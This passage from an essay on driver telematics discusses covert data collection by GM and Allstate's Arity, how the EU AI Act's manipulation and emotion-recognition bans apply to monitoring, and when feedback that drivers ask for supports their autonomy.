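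In the trial by Bell and colleagues, warning lights alone did not reduce risky driving, but lights plus coaching did. A firm that records its drivers and never coaches them would find it hard to argue that the recording makes anyone safer. It might still claim other purposes, such as proving who caused a crash, but those justify keeping a short clip, not a continuous record of someone's working life.

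### Drivers who did not know

Covert recording removes even the appearance of consent. Drivers who don't know about a monitor will drive the same with it as without it, so in the equation for the gap in claims, $J_1 = J_0$ and the behaviour effect is zero. A covert monitor can therefore only sort drivers, and it doesn't rely on volunteers to do so, because it collects data on everyone who has the car or the app, including people who would have refused.

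General Motors is the largest case so far. State attorneys general accused it of collecting and selling records of how and where millions of its customers drove, without properly telling them or getting their agreement (Walford, 2026, *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data*). The lawsuit concerned Smart Driver, a feature of GM's OnStar connected-car service. On 30 October 2026, Moon (2026) reported in *General Motors agrees to pay $220 million* that the company had settled. The $220 million goes to 35 states and Washington, D.C. (Richards, 2026, *GM, OnStar agree to $220M settlement over alleged sale of driver data*). GM had already agreed to pay California $12.75 million.

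GM argues that its user terms allowed it to share drivers' data, and customers dispute that they agreed to this. A nationwide class action was still unresolved in early November, according to The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026). If a clause in a new car's terms counts as consent, drivers may consent without knowing that their data is shared. A Chevrolet driver told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he learned why his premium had risen by 21% only after he asked a data broker for his file, which listed 640 trips.

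Smart Driver was partly visible to drivers because it offered them feedback on habits such as hard braking, and those who looked at it might have driven better as a result. But the chance of an insurance discount may be part of why monitoring works, and drivers who did not know that an insurer might see their data could not respond to that incentive. Keeping the buyer secret would therefore have removed some of the possible safety benefit without reducing the effect on premiums.

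Texas made a similar allegation against the insurer Allstate in January 2025. According to its lawsuit, Allstate's data subsidiary, Arity, paid the makers of popular phone apps to include its tracking software and built a database on more than 45 million Americans to sell to insurers. Allstate replied that Arity collects data only with consumers' consent and complies with the law. Texas also objected that the software could record a passenger in a taxi or a friend's car as the driver. Snapshot customers can correct an error like that in their trips, but people who don't know the record exists have no reason to check it.

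Covertly collected data would be valuable for research because it would show how people drive before they know about the monitor, which neither the insurers' records nor the Pennsylvania trial could show. Researchers can get much the same information from volunteers who agree to be recorded but are not told which habits the study is about.

### European law on manipulation and emotions

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems, and two of the bans are relevant to monitoring. Both have applied since February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

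The ban on manipulation covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

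This is much narrower than Susser and colleagues' definition, under which manipulation can be wrong even if it has no effect or benefits the target. The anxious customer who gets frightening messages on Sunday evenings would probably have no claim if they led her to drive more gently. An AI coach that pushed tired drivers to keep working might meet the test, because the likely harm is a crash.

The other ban stops employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count tiredness or pain as emotions, and its preamble gives fatigue detection in professional drivers as an example of what is excluded. The ban therefore covers a camera system that reports to a manager that a truck driver seems resentful, but not one that detects the driver's eyes closing. A system that detects anger at the wheel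 is harder to classify, because its seller could say that it is meant for safety.

The ban doesn't protect insurance customers, because it covers only workplaces and education. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required companies to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them, and providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI. The coaching avatar that looks like a driver's own manager would need such a notice in Europe. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest the notice wouldn't change much, because the law requires companies to disclose what the system is but not what it is trying to get the driver to do.

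These rules do little about sorting. A score that raises someone's premium without altering their decisions doesn't manipulate them. The Act will impose stricter duties on high-risk uses, which include pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance. Car insurance customers have to rely on data protection and insurance law instead.

### Feedback that people ask for

Some people want to be monitored. A driver who is ashamed of texting at the wheel and installs an app to stop it isn't giving up control, because the app helps him do what he has already decided to do. It also shows him how often he reaches for the phone, which he may not otherwise know. On Susser and colleagues' own account, this feedback could strengthen his autonomy, since he can think through his choice with better information and accept the reasons for it as his own. Likewise, Scanlon would lose no independence by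 hiring a decorator if he wanted one.

The trials offer some support for this view. Most of the Pennsylvania drivers who received feedback, and most of the monitored minibus drivers in Kenya, said that it had helped them. The Pennsylvania drivers who chose their own goal improved about as much as those who were assigned one, so an insurer could apparently let customers choose without much reducing the improvement during the programme, though it may fade a little sooner.

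But people can sign up for a discount without wanting the feedback. Far fewer of the new drivers in Driver2020 used the free app than had a telematics policy from an insurer, although some may have given up on installing the app. Still, the argument that monitoring serves people's own aims seems to hold only for a minority, though insurers apply it to everybody.

An insurer could find out which customers want the messages by giving the same discount to everyone who agrees to recording and letting them turn off the messages without affecting the price. It could also ask separately for permission to share the data with anyone else.

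A better argument for influencing drivers who don't want help is that bad driving kills other people. A pedestrian's safety doesn't depend on whether the driver welcomes a warning beep, and governments already limit speed without asking each driver to agree. An employee's cholesterol is mostly the employee's own concern, so an employer has a weaker claim to interfere. But this argument supports only monitoring that changes how people drive, and only the data needed for that change, so it doesn't justify an insurer recording drivers in secret.
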